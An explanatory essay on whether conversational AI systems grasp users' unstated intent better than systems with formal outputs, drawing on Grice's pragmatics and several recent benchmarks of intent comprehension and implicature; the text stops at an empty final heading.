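# Do AI systems that converse understand what users want better than systems that produce only formal outputs?

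## What does it mean to grasp the intent behind a task?

People who give a computer system a task usually want more than they say. AI companies now sell systems that act on ordinary-language instructions by editing files, writing programs or sending messages, so what a request leaves unsaid has practical consequences. Some of these systems converse with the user, while others return only a program, a database query, a plan or a proof that a computer can check. Whether a system that talks fluently is better at working out what people want, as one might naturally expect, depends partly on what counts as working it out. Philosophers and linguists took up that question long before any such system existed.

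*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses the request "Delete old documents to free up space" to illustrate a test for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on a device. The request names one action, one class of files and a reason, but the user also expects the agent to spare active projects and any file that has no backup. An agent that deleted the largest old documents first would follow the words and free the most space, but it might destroy the only copy of someone's thesis. An agent could also fail without doing damage, by deleting four hundred old text files that together take up almost no room, or by moving everything into a recycle bin on the same disk. Both count as deleting in most file menus, but neither frees the space the user wanted.

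The *literal meaning* of a request is what its words or symbols express apart from the situation. Its *pragmatic intent* is what the person making it wants done, including anything they leave unsaid and expect the hearer to work out.

### From the words to what the speaker wants

The best-known account of how hearers cross this gap is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice observes that people in conversation usually share some purpose, and he proposes that each expects the other to contribute what that purpose calls for at that moment. He calls this the cooperative principle. It includes more specific maxims, which require speakers to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Speakers often break these maxims, but a hearer who assumes the speaker is cooperative will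 look for an interpretation of the remark that fits their shared purpose.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stopped car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver concludes that it may well be open. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way, without saying it, an *implicature*. The same sentence can carry different implicatures in different settings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, "I have to work" means "no" when the question is about going to a party. If the question were about plans for the day, it could mean just that the speaker is going to work.

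To draw such a conclusion, according to Grice, a hearer relies on the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know that they do. The last condition is harder for an AI agent to meet, because the user often has no idea what it can see. A colleague at the next desk may know that the user's laptop has no backup, and the user may know that he knows.

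Two other features of implicatures also apply to requests. A speaker can cancel an implicature. If the user adds "including the ones with no backup", the request no longer implies an exception for those documents, and the user hasn't contradicted anything. Implicatures are also often indefinite, because several explanations may fit a remark equally well. Someone who asks for old documents to be deleted rarely has a complete list of exceptions in mind.

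Grice stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and he said himself that the scheme had to be widened to cover directing what other people do, as we do when we set them tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his term "implicature" strictly applies only where the speaker says that something is the case, though commands work in much the same way. It also records objections to the whole theory, including that its principles predict implicatures speakers do not convey and that the maxims conflict with one another. But Grice thought of talk as one kind of purposive behaviour among others, and his parallels from outside conversation suit a machine that acts, because the helper in them need not speak. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. If I am baking a cake and need sugar, I do not expect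 to be handed salt.

Some of what a user wants is not an implicature at all. On Grice's definition, the speaker has to think that the hearer is able to work the unsaid thing out. A user who has never given a thought to backups has implicated nothing about them, and would still be furious to lose the only copy of a file. Pragmatic intent includes such cases, so it is wider than implicature. (It is also a different thing from what Grice called a reflexive intention, which a speaker has, according to the handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, when she intends the hearer to recognise that very intention.)

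### Indirect and underspecified requests

Some requests are not phrased as requests. "Do you know the time?" literally asks what the hearer knows, but people normally use it to ask for the time. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, calls these the literal and indirect meanings and points out that the speaker may intend both. "Yes, I do, it's six" answers both. "It's six" is enough on its own, because anyone who tells you the time must know it. A hearer who says only "Yes, I do" has either misunderstood or is refusing to help. Clark found support for his model in five telephone experiments, in which 950 local merchants received ordinary requests for information.

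English speakers understand "Can you pass the salt?" as a request partly through a convention they learn early. No such convention covers "This soup needs salt". To recognize that remark as a request, the hearer has to know that the two are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted the soup and that the salt is within the hearer's reach. Clark argues that hearers also rely on the speaker's goals and on the plan that the remark serves.

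A request is *underspecified* when several outcomes would satisfy it literally but the user wants only some of them. Suppose someone asks for a program to remove duplicate entries from a customer list. One program keeps each customer's oldest entry and another keeps the newest. Both remove the duplicates, but only one might keep the right addresses. The document request is direct, but it is underspecified in the same way.

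Such requests cause trouble in practice. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*, a study of usage logs from a large industrial programming tool, interprets how often developers reworded their requests as a sign that they struggled to convey their intent. It groups what they left out into five common kinds. Language models, the programs behind most current AI assistants, do meet some requirements that users leave unstated. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don’t Say*, put the rate at 41.1%. They also found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%. That fragility is a reason for caution about treating the 41.1% as evidence that models understand intent, since a model may meet an unstated requirement because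 its default behavior happens to suit most people, without having inferred anything about the particular user.

### What counts as a formal output

A *formal output* is an answer in a language with exact rules. A proof system returns a proof that a computer can check step by step. A program synthesiser returns a program that meets a specification, such as a set of sample inputs and their correct results. A query generator returns a database query, and a planner returns a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The rules determine whether the answer is well formed, and often what will happen when a computer runs it. They can't determine whether the answer is what the user wanted, since a valid command could still delete the only copy of the user's thesis.

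Nor does a formal output rule out a cooperative response. Clark remarks that a person can answer a request to borrow a dollar by reaching for his wallet, and a well-chosen command can answer a request in the same way. (Linguists use "formal competence" for something else, which van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, describe as the command of linguistic rules and patterns that lets someone produce coherent language.)

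### Four properties behind one word

The word "conversational" covers four properties of a system that vary independently. The first is its training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, while a *chat-tuned model* has been trained further on instructions, dialogues or human preferences so that it acts as an assistant. The second is the form of its input, which may be ordinary language or symbols, and the third is the form of its output. The fourth is whether it can exchange turns with the user, and so ask a question before it acts.

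| System | Training | Input | Output | Can it ask the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | None: programmers write the rules | Starting situation, goal and possible actions, in symbols | Sequence of actions | No |
| Query generator with a language model inside | General text, often followed by questions paired with queries | Question in ordinary language | Database query | Usually not |
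| Agents in the test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | General text, then instructions and dialogues | Request in ordinary language | Structured actions, each with a short rationale | No |
| Chat assistant | General text, then instructions and dialogues | Ordinary language | Ordinary language, sometimes code | Yes |

The agents in the third row are hard to classify as either conversational or formal-output systems. They include well-known chat models, such as versions of GPT-5 and Claude, but in the test they receive a request in plain English and return actions in a fixed format, naming an object, an operation and its settings. They can look around the simulated phone for up to 50 steps, but they cannot ask the user questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this restriction by arguing that background assistants often work when nobody wants to be interrupted.

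In many current systems with formal outputs, a language model writes the proof, program or query, and a separate program may then check or run it. "Formal only" therefore seldom means "without language", and a chat assistant and a formal system usually differ in several ways that could explain a difference in their results. If a chat assistant handled the document request better than a classical planner did, it might have learned from text how people feel about losing files, the person who wrote the planner's goal in symbols might have left out the part about backups, or the assistant might have asked the user. Each explanation suggests a different way to build a better system.

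### Having the information, inferring the intent, acting on it

"Grasping the intent" also covers three things. A system has to have or be able to get information about what the user wants, infer the intent from that information, and act accordingly.

A recorded run from the test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter contains all of these. A user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can share a podcast, one earbud each. The phone's mono setting is off, so each earbud would play a different channel, and the balance is set heavily to one side. The user mentions neither fact. The agent reads the audio settings, notes that each earbud should get the full sound, turns mono on, centres the balance and restarts the podcast, which the settings change had paused. If the agent had never opened the audio settings, it would have lacked the information. If it had read them but missed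 their relevance to sharing earbuds, it would have failed to infer the intent. It could also have written out the right reasoning but stopped once the AirPods were connected.

These failures can be hard to tell apart by observing an agent's behavior. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent had met some of the requirements and missed others, concentrating on cases where it could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted without first checking the calendar or the existing settings. Others switched on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or made a permanent change without checking whether it should be temporary. An agent that does not look lacks the information, but it may have failed to look because it never inferred that there was anything to look for. The missed settings are even more ambiguous, because the phone ends up in the same state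 whether the agent did not see the need or saw it and did nothing.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models tested, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure doesn't measure how often everyday requests go wrong.

### The simplest argument on each side

The simplest argument for conversational systems is that conversation is practice in reading intentions. People in conversation constantly rely on implicatures and indirect requests, and they correct each other's misreadings. A system trained on a lot of conversation has therefore encountered many examples of how people's words relate to what they want. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) finds the theoretical core of this argument in Reto Gubelmann's view that a community's norms of language use leave traces in the training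 data, which language models can in principle learn. Training on dialogues and human preferences would add more direct practice.

Others argue, however, that a system can produce fluent talk without reading any intentions. Gvoždiak traces this argument to the Chinese Room, in which the philosopher John Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know, by following rules for handling the symbols. Van Dijk and colleagues report Murray Shanahan's version, which concerns language models. In his version, someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text, and "Amsterdam" is a good answer to that. On this view, good conversation is not evidence that a system grasps intent. Formal systems would not necessarily do better, since a planner that receives its goal in symbols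 has not read anybody's intentions either.

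## How can grasp of intent be measured?

Unless researchers look inside a model, they can judge whether it grasps intent only from its output, and fluent output alone proves little. They therefore establish what a speaker wants before the test and check whether the system's output depends on it in the right way. In some tests, the system picks the speaker's meaning from a list. In others, it replies to a remark that isn't meant literally, or researchers check that its answers stay consistent when people word the same request differently. A system that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another.

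### Choosing the right interpretation

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run on a large scale. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) builds one from 49 existing datasets, which range from flight bookings and bank queries to hate speech, propaganda and scientific citations. It rewrites the datasets' terse labels, about 2,000 in all, as fuller statements. The label "uses", for example, becomes a statement that the writer cites a paper to use its data or methods. Each item consists of a text, a question about the intent behind it and up to ten statements to choose from, with the wrong ones drawn at random from the same dataset.

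There are two test sets. The All Set has 12,909 items, with no more than 500 from any one dataset, and the Gem Set has 470 harder ones. The score is F1, which rewards a model for choosing the correct statements and penalizes it for choosing others. Random guessing would score 15.2%, and Yin and colleagues estimate that people would score about 81.1%. They tested 20 models:

| Family | Models | All Set (%) | Gem Set (%) |
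|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70B, 8B, 3B | 43.9, 28.4, 27.1 | 4.1, 4.2, 4.2 |
| Qwen3 | 32B, 8B, 4B | 44.2, 37.7, 38.1 | 3.8, 6.6, 6.1 |
| Olmo 3 | 32B, 7B | 43.3, 32.6 | 3.8, 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B, E4B, E2B | 49.4, 45.9, 40.5 | 3.0, 2.8, 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | full, mini, nano | 50.7, 44.0, 40.4 | 11.7, 7.1, 8.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.7, 55.4, 51.0 | 21.5, 24.7, 11.8 |
| Claude 4 | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 57.3, 50.4, 46.6 | 16.6, 10.9, 5.8 |

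Seventeen of the 20 models did worse than guessing on the Gem Set. The set contains only items that all 11 open models (the first four families) had failed on their first run, so those models' low scores largely result from how the items were chosen. Llama 3 70B scored zero with the options in their original order and between 5% and 6% once Yin and colleagues shuffled them. The other nine models' scores are more informative because those models were not used to select the items. Even so, items that every open model fails are more likely to have an official answer that is wrong or debatable.

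The human figure is also weak. It comes mostly from how far each dataset's annotators agreed with one another, which doesn't measure how often a person would choose the official answer, and 29 of the 49 datasets supplied no figure. The All Set scores are better evidence, although Yin and colleagues tested the nine proprietary models on three random samples of 470 items each to save money. The best model still got many items wrong on those samples.

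Further training on 262,759 labelled examples raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 38.1% to 70.5% on the All Set, well above every proprietary model, and from 3.6% to 32.5% on the Gem Set. (The main results give its Gem Set score before this training as 6.1%, apparently because they use runs with an extra prompt about intent.) Yin and colleagues also left each of the 12 subject domains out of the training in turn and tested the model on the missing one. Averaged over the domains, the gain on the All Set was about 26 points when the training covered every domain and about 6 points when it left out the one being tested. For empathetic responses, the gain fell from 50 points to 1. Their conclusion that the improvement generalizes strongly therefore seems generous. Much of the gain probably came from learning how each dataset's annotators divide up intents.

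A label can also capture only part of an intention. For the request to delete old documents, the correct option might be "to free up storage space", and a system could choose it without considering backups. The list of options also makes the task easier, because somebody has already thought of the right reading and written it down. And many of the items concern intentions towards someone else, such as a propagandist's intentions towards his readers. Recognising these is a skill, but such items don't include a request to the system.

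Interpretation scores may also depend on whether the speaker uses words. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, tested models on dialogues in which one person answers only through non-verbal behavior. Accuracy at inferring the indirect meaning was up to 60 percentage points lower than with spoken answers, though including examples in the prompt helped.

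### Replying to what the speaker meant

If someone asks you whether a shop will be busy on Christmas Eve, you might answer "Is the Pope Catholic?" A listener who replies that the Pope is Catholic hasn't understood that you meant yes. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) used non-literal answers like this to test whether models that can choose the right interpretation also respond in line with it.

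Each item was a short story in which a character made a non-literal remark: an indirect request, an ironic comment, a metaphor or a remark that flouted one of Grice's maxims. The model being tested wrote the listener's reply. GPT-4 had already written two reference replies, one that fit the speaker's true intention and one that fit a literal misreading. GPT-4 then judged which of the two the model's reply resembled more, so a model whose replies did not depend on the intention would score about 50%.

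The five chat-tuned models, from the Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr families, averaged between 50% and 55%. They generally did better when they only had to choose the intention from a list. This difference was clear for flouted maxims. When a character remarked on the pleasant weather during a conversation about a bad date, models failed to treat this as an attempt to change the subject. Their replies to such remarks scored below chance.

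Yerukola and colleagues then tried to find the source of the difficulty. Mistral's model reached only about 60% when asked to spell out the intention before replying, and about 75% when told the true intention and the kind of non-literal language used. So inferring the intention was a good part of the problem, but even when told the intention, the model often wrote a reply closer to the literal misreading.

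That last finding, however, depends on the judge. In one example, a character called Kelly exaggerates by talking about reading a million books. "That sounds like a great plan" counts as a suitable reply, while calling it an ambitious reading list counts as taking her literally. A friend who understood Kelly might say either. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 77% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 80% of the time. Its scoring is therefore about as good as a person's, but people also disagree on this task.

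These models are now several generations old. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested a related contrast on 14 models, most of them newer, by comparing how well each one judged and produced language on the same items. One task uses questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" To do well as a speaker, a model has to challenge the assumption in its own answer, and as a judge it has to recognise whether somebody else's answer has done so.

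Many models were better at judging responses than at producing them. On one set of false-assumption questions, Mistral-7B challenged the assumption in 2% of its own answers but judged more than 30% of answers correctly. Larger models showed a smaller gap, or none. GPT-4o did about equally well in both roles on that set, and it gave a good answer to 97% of the items it judged correctly, compared with 3% of those it misjudged. Another task tested small word choices, such as "the sun" or "a sun". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges.

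So language models do not always show the gap that the Pope study found, and it can run in the opposite direction. Sieker and Zarrieß tested newer models, but not on implicature. One of their three tasks is plain deduction, and some models broke the required answer format so often that their scores mean little. It is unclear whether today's best models still choose the right reading of an ironic remark more reliably than they reply to it appropriately.

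### Keeping the answer steady when only the wording changes

Both kinds of test share a weakness. A model may give a suitable answer because the wording resembles something in its training text, and it might have answered differently if the request had been worded another way. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a measure designed around this problem. In an example from its lay summary, a traveller at an airport who asks for the fastest way to Terminal B has the same goal as one who asks for a shortcut because the flight is boarding soon, but a different goal from one who asks how crowded Terminal B is.

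By their definition, a model comprehends intent if it is both consistent, giving the same distribution of answers to prompts with the same intent, and sensitive, giving different distributions to prompts with different intents. They use distributions because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Hardly any model could meet this definition strictly, since a change of wording might make "three" slightly more likely than "3". They therefore allow an evaluator to ignore small differences and compare only the aspect of the answer that matters, such as the number it gives.

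To turn this into a score, let R be the model's response expressed as a number, I the intent and P the wording of the prompt. Variance, written Var, is the average squared distance from the mean, and E stands for an average. The variance of the responses then splits into three parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R|I]) + E[Var(E[R|I,P]|I)] + E[Var(R|I,P)]

This follows from applying a standard rule of probability twice. Total variance equals the variance between groups plus the average variance within them. Grouping the responses by intent gives the first term, which measures how much the average response changes with the intent. Grouping the responses for each intent by wording splits the remaining variance into the second and third terms. The second measures how much the average response changes when only the wording changes, and the third measures how much responses vary when the model receives the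 same prompt again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks a model how many minutes it takes to reach the station on foot and by bicycle, wording each question in two ways. The model's answers average 10 and 8 for the two walking prompts, and 4 and 2 for the two cycling prompts. All four prompts are equally common, and repeated answers to any one of them have a variance of 1.

- The averages for the two intents are 9 and 3. Each is 3 away from the overall average of 6, so the part due to intent is 3² = 9.
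- Within each intent, the average for each wording is 1 away from the average for that intent, so the part due to wording is 1² = 1.
- The remainder is 1.

The total variance is 11, and intent explains 9/11 of it, or about 82%.

Kunievsky and Evans add two summary figures. The first is the intent part divided by the sum of the intent and wording parts, or 9/10 here. The second, the Intent Comprehension Index, is the harmonic mean of that figure and the intent share, or 6/7 (about 0.86). The index is high only if intent explains much of the variance and wording explains little.

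For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions on each of five topics: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had a blank with 12 possible fillings, and these were the intents. One question was how many kilocalories an adult uses in an hour of some activity, with fillings that included walking, swimming, typing and reading. To vary the wording, GPT-4.1 translated each question through two other languages and back into English, and a selection procedure kept the ten most varied versions that passed a check for meaning. Two people reviewed a sample and judged that 95% and 91% of the versions preserved the intent. Five chat-tuned models (LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion) then answered each version about 25 times, giving nearly 1.8 million answers.

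Intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two smaller LLaMA models and about 50% for the other three. Across all five, the average was about 39% for intent, 16% for wording and 46% for the remainder. Gemma 12B did about as well as LLaMA 70B, so size was not the only factor. The larger models were more sensitive to wording, and the smaller ones did better on the ratio that leaves out the remainder, but this doesn't mean the smaller models grasped intent better. When LLaMA 3B estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, 93% of the variance was remainder, so neither the time nor the wording made much difference to its answers.

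Wording explained 69% of the variance in a model's answers to one question, which asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Some wordings drew answers of around 40 hours, while others drew 60 to 80 or more than 100. Kunievsky and Evans also tested categorical answers by having models approve or reject loans. Rewording the bank's instructions visibly shifted LLaMA 70B's decisions on the same applicants.

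### Is sensitivity to intent the same as being right about it?

Suppose the model in the toy case swapped its answers, so that the questions about walking got 4 and 2 and those about cycling got 10 and 8. The model would be wrong about both, yet the variance would still split into 9, 1 and 1. The measure shows that the answers depend on the intent, but not whether they depend on it in the right way.

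Kunievsky and Evans accept this. They give the example of a model whose economic data stop in 2020. It may answer a question about 2023 with the same outdated figures however the question is worded, and they count this as understanding the question but lacking the facts. That seems fair for outdated figures, but a swapped answer is more troubling because the model may have mistaken one question for the other, and the measure cannot distinguish the two cases. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting R record whether an answer is correct. The split then shows whether errors cluster on certain intents or certain wordings. But a model that is always right and one that is always wrong both have zero variance, so one also needs the ordinary accuracy score.

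The intent share also depends on which intents the testers choose. If the averages for cycling in the toy case were 8 and 6, closer to those for walking, the part due to intent would fall from 9 to 1 and its share from 82% to 33%, even though wording affected the model no more than before. The shares are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but a share of 50% has no meaning by itself.

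A larger limitation for requests is that the experiment tests only intents that are expressed in the words. A question about swimming says "swimming". A high score therefore shows that a model follows what a request says however it is phrased, but not that it can work out what the user left unsaid. Sometimes the model should also be sensitive to wording. Kunievsky and Evans count "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?" as another way of asking for the fastest route, but a traveller with three hours to spare might ask the same thing. A model that replied more calmly to this question than to one about missing a flight might have understood the traveller well.

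The measure could also overstate how well a formal system grasps intent. A classical planner receives its goal in symbols, so the same goal always arrives in the same form and wording explains none of the variance. If R were the length of the plan, and different goals led to plans of different lengths, intent would explain all of the variance. The planner would get a perfect score for comprehending intent, although only the person who wrote the goal in symbols had comprehended it.

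### A fair comparison

None of these results shows whether conversation helps. The models in all three main experiments were already chat-tuned or instruction-tuned, and differed in size, training data and much else. A fair comparison would start from one base model and vary three things independently: whether its further training is conversational or task-only, whether it answers in prose or in a formal language, and whether it may ask the user questions. All eight resulting versions would receive the same requests in ordinary language from people who really want the tasks done, and the score would be how often those people accept the result.

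| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference in acceptance would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational or task-only training | Output and permission to ask | The effect of practice in dialogue |
| Prose or formal output | Training and permission to ask | The effect of having to give the answer in exact terms |
| Permission to ask | Training and output | The value of what the user can add |

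If conversational training used only prose and task-only training used only programs, each version of the model would do best in the format it was trained on, and this could be mistaken for a difference in understanding. Both kinds of training should therefore include both formats and draw on the same people and tasks. Conversational training would consist of exchanges over several turns, and task-only training would consist of single requests, each paired with a result that the user accepted. The base model would already have been trained on many conversations from the internet, so the comparison would measure the effect of additional conversational training. It could not show how a system with no exposure to conversation would behave.

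Prose answers add a difficulty because somebody has to carry them out. If a version wrote "delete the old documents you no longer need", a sensible assistant following the advice might keep the user's thesis, and the version would get credit for the assistant's judgment. One solution is to have the same simple program turn every prose answer into actions, without filling any gaps. The users should then see only the result, such as a list of deleted files, since a friendly explanation might persuade them to accept a poor one. It would also help to ask them again a month later, because someone who had never thought about backups might accept the result on the day and only afterwards discover what was missing.

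Researchers could test how much acceptance depends on phrasing by having other people reword each request and asking the user to confirm that the new version still asks for the same thing. The variance split would then apply, with R as whether the user accepted the result.

Finally, the three factors may affect one another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when neither version is allowed to ask questions, users accept 60% of results after conversational training and 50% after task-only training. When both are allowed to ask, users accept 80% and 60%. Conversational training would then raise acceptance by 10 points without questions and by 20 points with them. The first 10 points would be evidence of better inference from the request. The other 10 would come from asking better questions or using the answers better. Researchers who tested only systems that were allowed to ask questions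 would have attributed all 20 points to a better grasp of the original request.

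## Does training for conversation improve the grasp of implied meaning?

Researchers have tested one part of that comparison, the effect of training, by giving a model the same questions before and after its developers turned it into an assistant. The assistant usually does better, but how much better depends heavily on the test.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

If you type "My laptop is full. What should I delete?" into a base model, it may answer or add three more questions, because web pages often continue that way. Two further stages of training usually turn a base model into an assistant.

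The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by prediction but now predicts good responses to example requests. The second is preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the older method, developers train a separate model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the assistant without a separate rating model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

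Training on raters' preferences could teach a model to read intentions. Suppose one answer tells the laptop's owner to delete the largest files and the other suggests checking the backup first. If raters keep preferring the second, training rewards a correct guess about what such people want. But if both answers give the same advice and raters prefer the warmer one, training rewards only the tone. The data show which answer raters preferred, but usually not their reasons.

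It's also possible that the base model could already infer what people meant before chat-tuning. Novels and forum threads are full of remarks followed by other people's reactions, and predicting a host's reply to "I have to work" is easier if you know that the guest has just declined the invitation. If so, chat-tuning might only make an existing ability easier to use.

A pleasant manner can't improve a model's score on a test that only asks it to choose between "yes" and "no", but it might on a test that asks for a written explanation.

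### Tests with fixed answers

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 short exchanges in which an indirect answer means yes or no. In one, the reply to a party invitation is "I have to work". The model receives two versions of the text, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and is right if it gives the "no" version a higher probability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not reveal probabilities, so they had to write "yes" or "no" themselves. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

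| Further training | Models | No examples in the prompt (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Eight base models, including GPT-3 | 51–61 | 53–69 |
| Dialogues | BlenderBot | 53 | 53 |
| Tasks, with one instruction for each dataset | T0, Flan-T5 | 56, 61 | 47, 62 |
| Tasks, with a new instruction for each example | Six models from OpenAI and Cohere | 60–82 | 74–82 |

BlenderBot, the model trained on dialogues, barely beat guessing, while models trained on varied instructions did best. This suggests that conversation isn't what helps, but it is weak evidence about dialogue training in general, because BlenderBot was the only model of its kind in the test and had just 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). OpenAI also had not disclosed how it trained its models, which limits the comparison further.

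The cleanest comparison is between two 52-billion-parameter models from Cohere, a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Without examples, the base model scored 58.5% and the tuned one 60.2%. With one example in the prompt, the scores were 63.0% and 72.8%, and with five they were 65.1% and 75.4%. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the examples mainly showed the tuned model what form of answer to give. When they repeated the experiment with random labels on the examples, the tuned model's performance did not drop. So tuning added about ten points on this test once the prompt made the task clear.

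A good score on this test doesn't guarantee a good reply. One of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models scored 70.6% without being shown examples, but when asked "Have you seen my phone?", it answered that it had.

Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) found in *PUB* that chat-tuning clearly helped the smaller Llama 2 models, but the largest base models did about as well as their chat versions. Their Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark has 14 multiple-choice tasks and about 28,000 items, covering implicature, presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted) and reference. They report each model's best result over four ways of asking, with and without examples. This probably narrows the gap between base and chat models, since a base model that does badly with one format may do better with another, but it is also a fairer way to compare what the models can infer.

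Models that perform about equally well can still misread implied meaning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model classed "I have reservations at the new French place", a reply to a question about dinner plans, as a yes with conditions. Accuracy on figures of speech also fell by about 20% on average when a hint explained why the wrong reading was wrong instead of why the right one was right. Sravanthi and colleagues suspect that the models were partly relying on overlaps in wording.

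Flan-T5 did far better than its base model, T5, and approached human scores on many of these tasks. But on the yes-or-no test, it did no better than the best base model. It was tuned on standard language-processing tasks, so it may have been trained on questions like those in the benchmark. Tuning that raises scores on one test of implied meaning therefore may not raise them on another.

### Written explanations

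*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) follows the same models through each stage of training. Its dataset, ALTPRAG, uses what linguists call alternatives, the other ways a speaker could have said much the same thing. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up." The other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why somebody might prefer it to the other.

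GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked the 1,298 resulting items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Swapping the order of the replies doubled the set to 1,300. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations out of ten against the references and, separately, compared explanations in pairs.

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10. After preference training, scores were generally 8 or higher. The pairwise results show how often the more fully trained version won:

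| Model | Supervised against base (%) | Preference-trained against supervised (%) | Preference-trained against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72 | 77 | about 90 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 90 | 89 |

These effects are much larger than those on fixed-answer tests, and they do not shrink in the large models, except in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose supervised version lost to the base model more often than it won. One organisation, AI2, made all of the tuned versions, so a different tuning recipe might give a different pattern.

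It is unclear how much of this reflects a better grasp of intentions. In one item, a painter asks his brother "Can you move the ladder?", and the task was to explain the reply "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now." The explanations from all three versions of OLMo-2 7B identified a willingness to help. The base model's explanation also wrongly stated that the alternative reply might not be an offer to move the ladder, although that reply contains the words "I'll move it now". The supervised version avoided this mistake by not mentioning the alternative. The preference-trained version added that the chosen reply makes the speaker look reliable and considerate, which Yu and colleagues count as greater sensitivity to social context. It may be, but assistants also learn to add such remarks when asked for an explanation, and the reference explanations came from another assistant.

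Yu and colleagues told the judge to ignore format, and its choices agreed reasonably well with those of two trained annotators. But the references can miss a possible meaning. In one item, taken from an older multiple-choice test, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly on her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) print the original question in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, and its official answer is that the pupil is not very clever. ALTPRAG adds the reply "I think she will fit right in with some guidance", which the reference describes as optimistic and affirming her strengths. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar explanation and got 10 out of 10, though neither explanation mentioned that the teacher might be joking.

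### Why the studies disagree about base models

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already have some grasp of implied meaning, whereas the base models that Ruis and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Yu and colleagues reran the yes-or-no test on newer base models, again without examples. The three sizes of OLMo-2 scored 71.7%, 70.5% and 75.5%, about as well as OpenAI's instruction-tuned models before GPT-4 had done. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 57.7%, and even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion scored 63.8%. The earlier finding seems to have been true of the base models of its time. (The exchanges come from a dataset published in 2020, so the newer models could have met some of them in training.)

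The designs also favour different conclusions. Guessing would average 50% on the yes-or-no test, but nobody knows what explanations that missed the point would average on ALTPRAG's ten-point scale. In one item, Callie arrives two hours late for a dinner party. The host thanks her for fitting them into her busy schedule, and she answers that it's a good thing she is fashionably late. A base model took her answer as gratitude, and the judge still gave that explanation a 5. An average of 6 therefore needn't indicate much understanding. The averages also leave out answers that the judge considered nonsense, which base models produce more often.

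Finally, Yu and colleagues gave every model a prompt with instructions and sample answers in the style of an assistant. None of the samples concerned implied meaning, but they demonstrated the kind of text to produce. This is a sensible way to find out what a base model can infer, but the prompt provides some of what a model would otherwise get from chat-tuning.

### Does the form of the answer matter?

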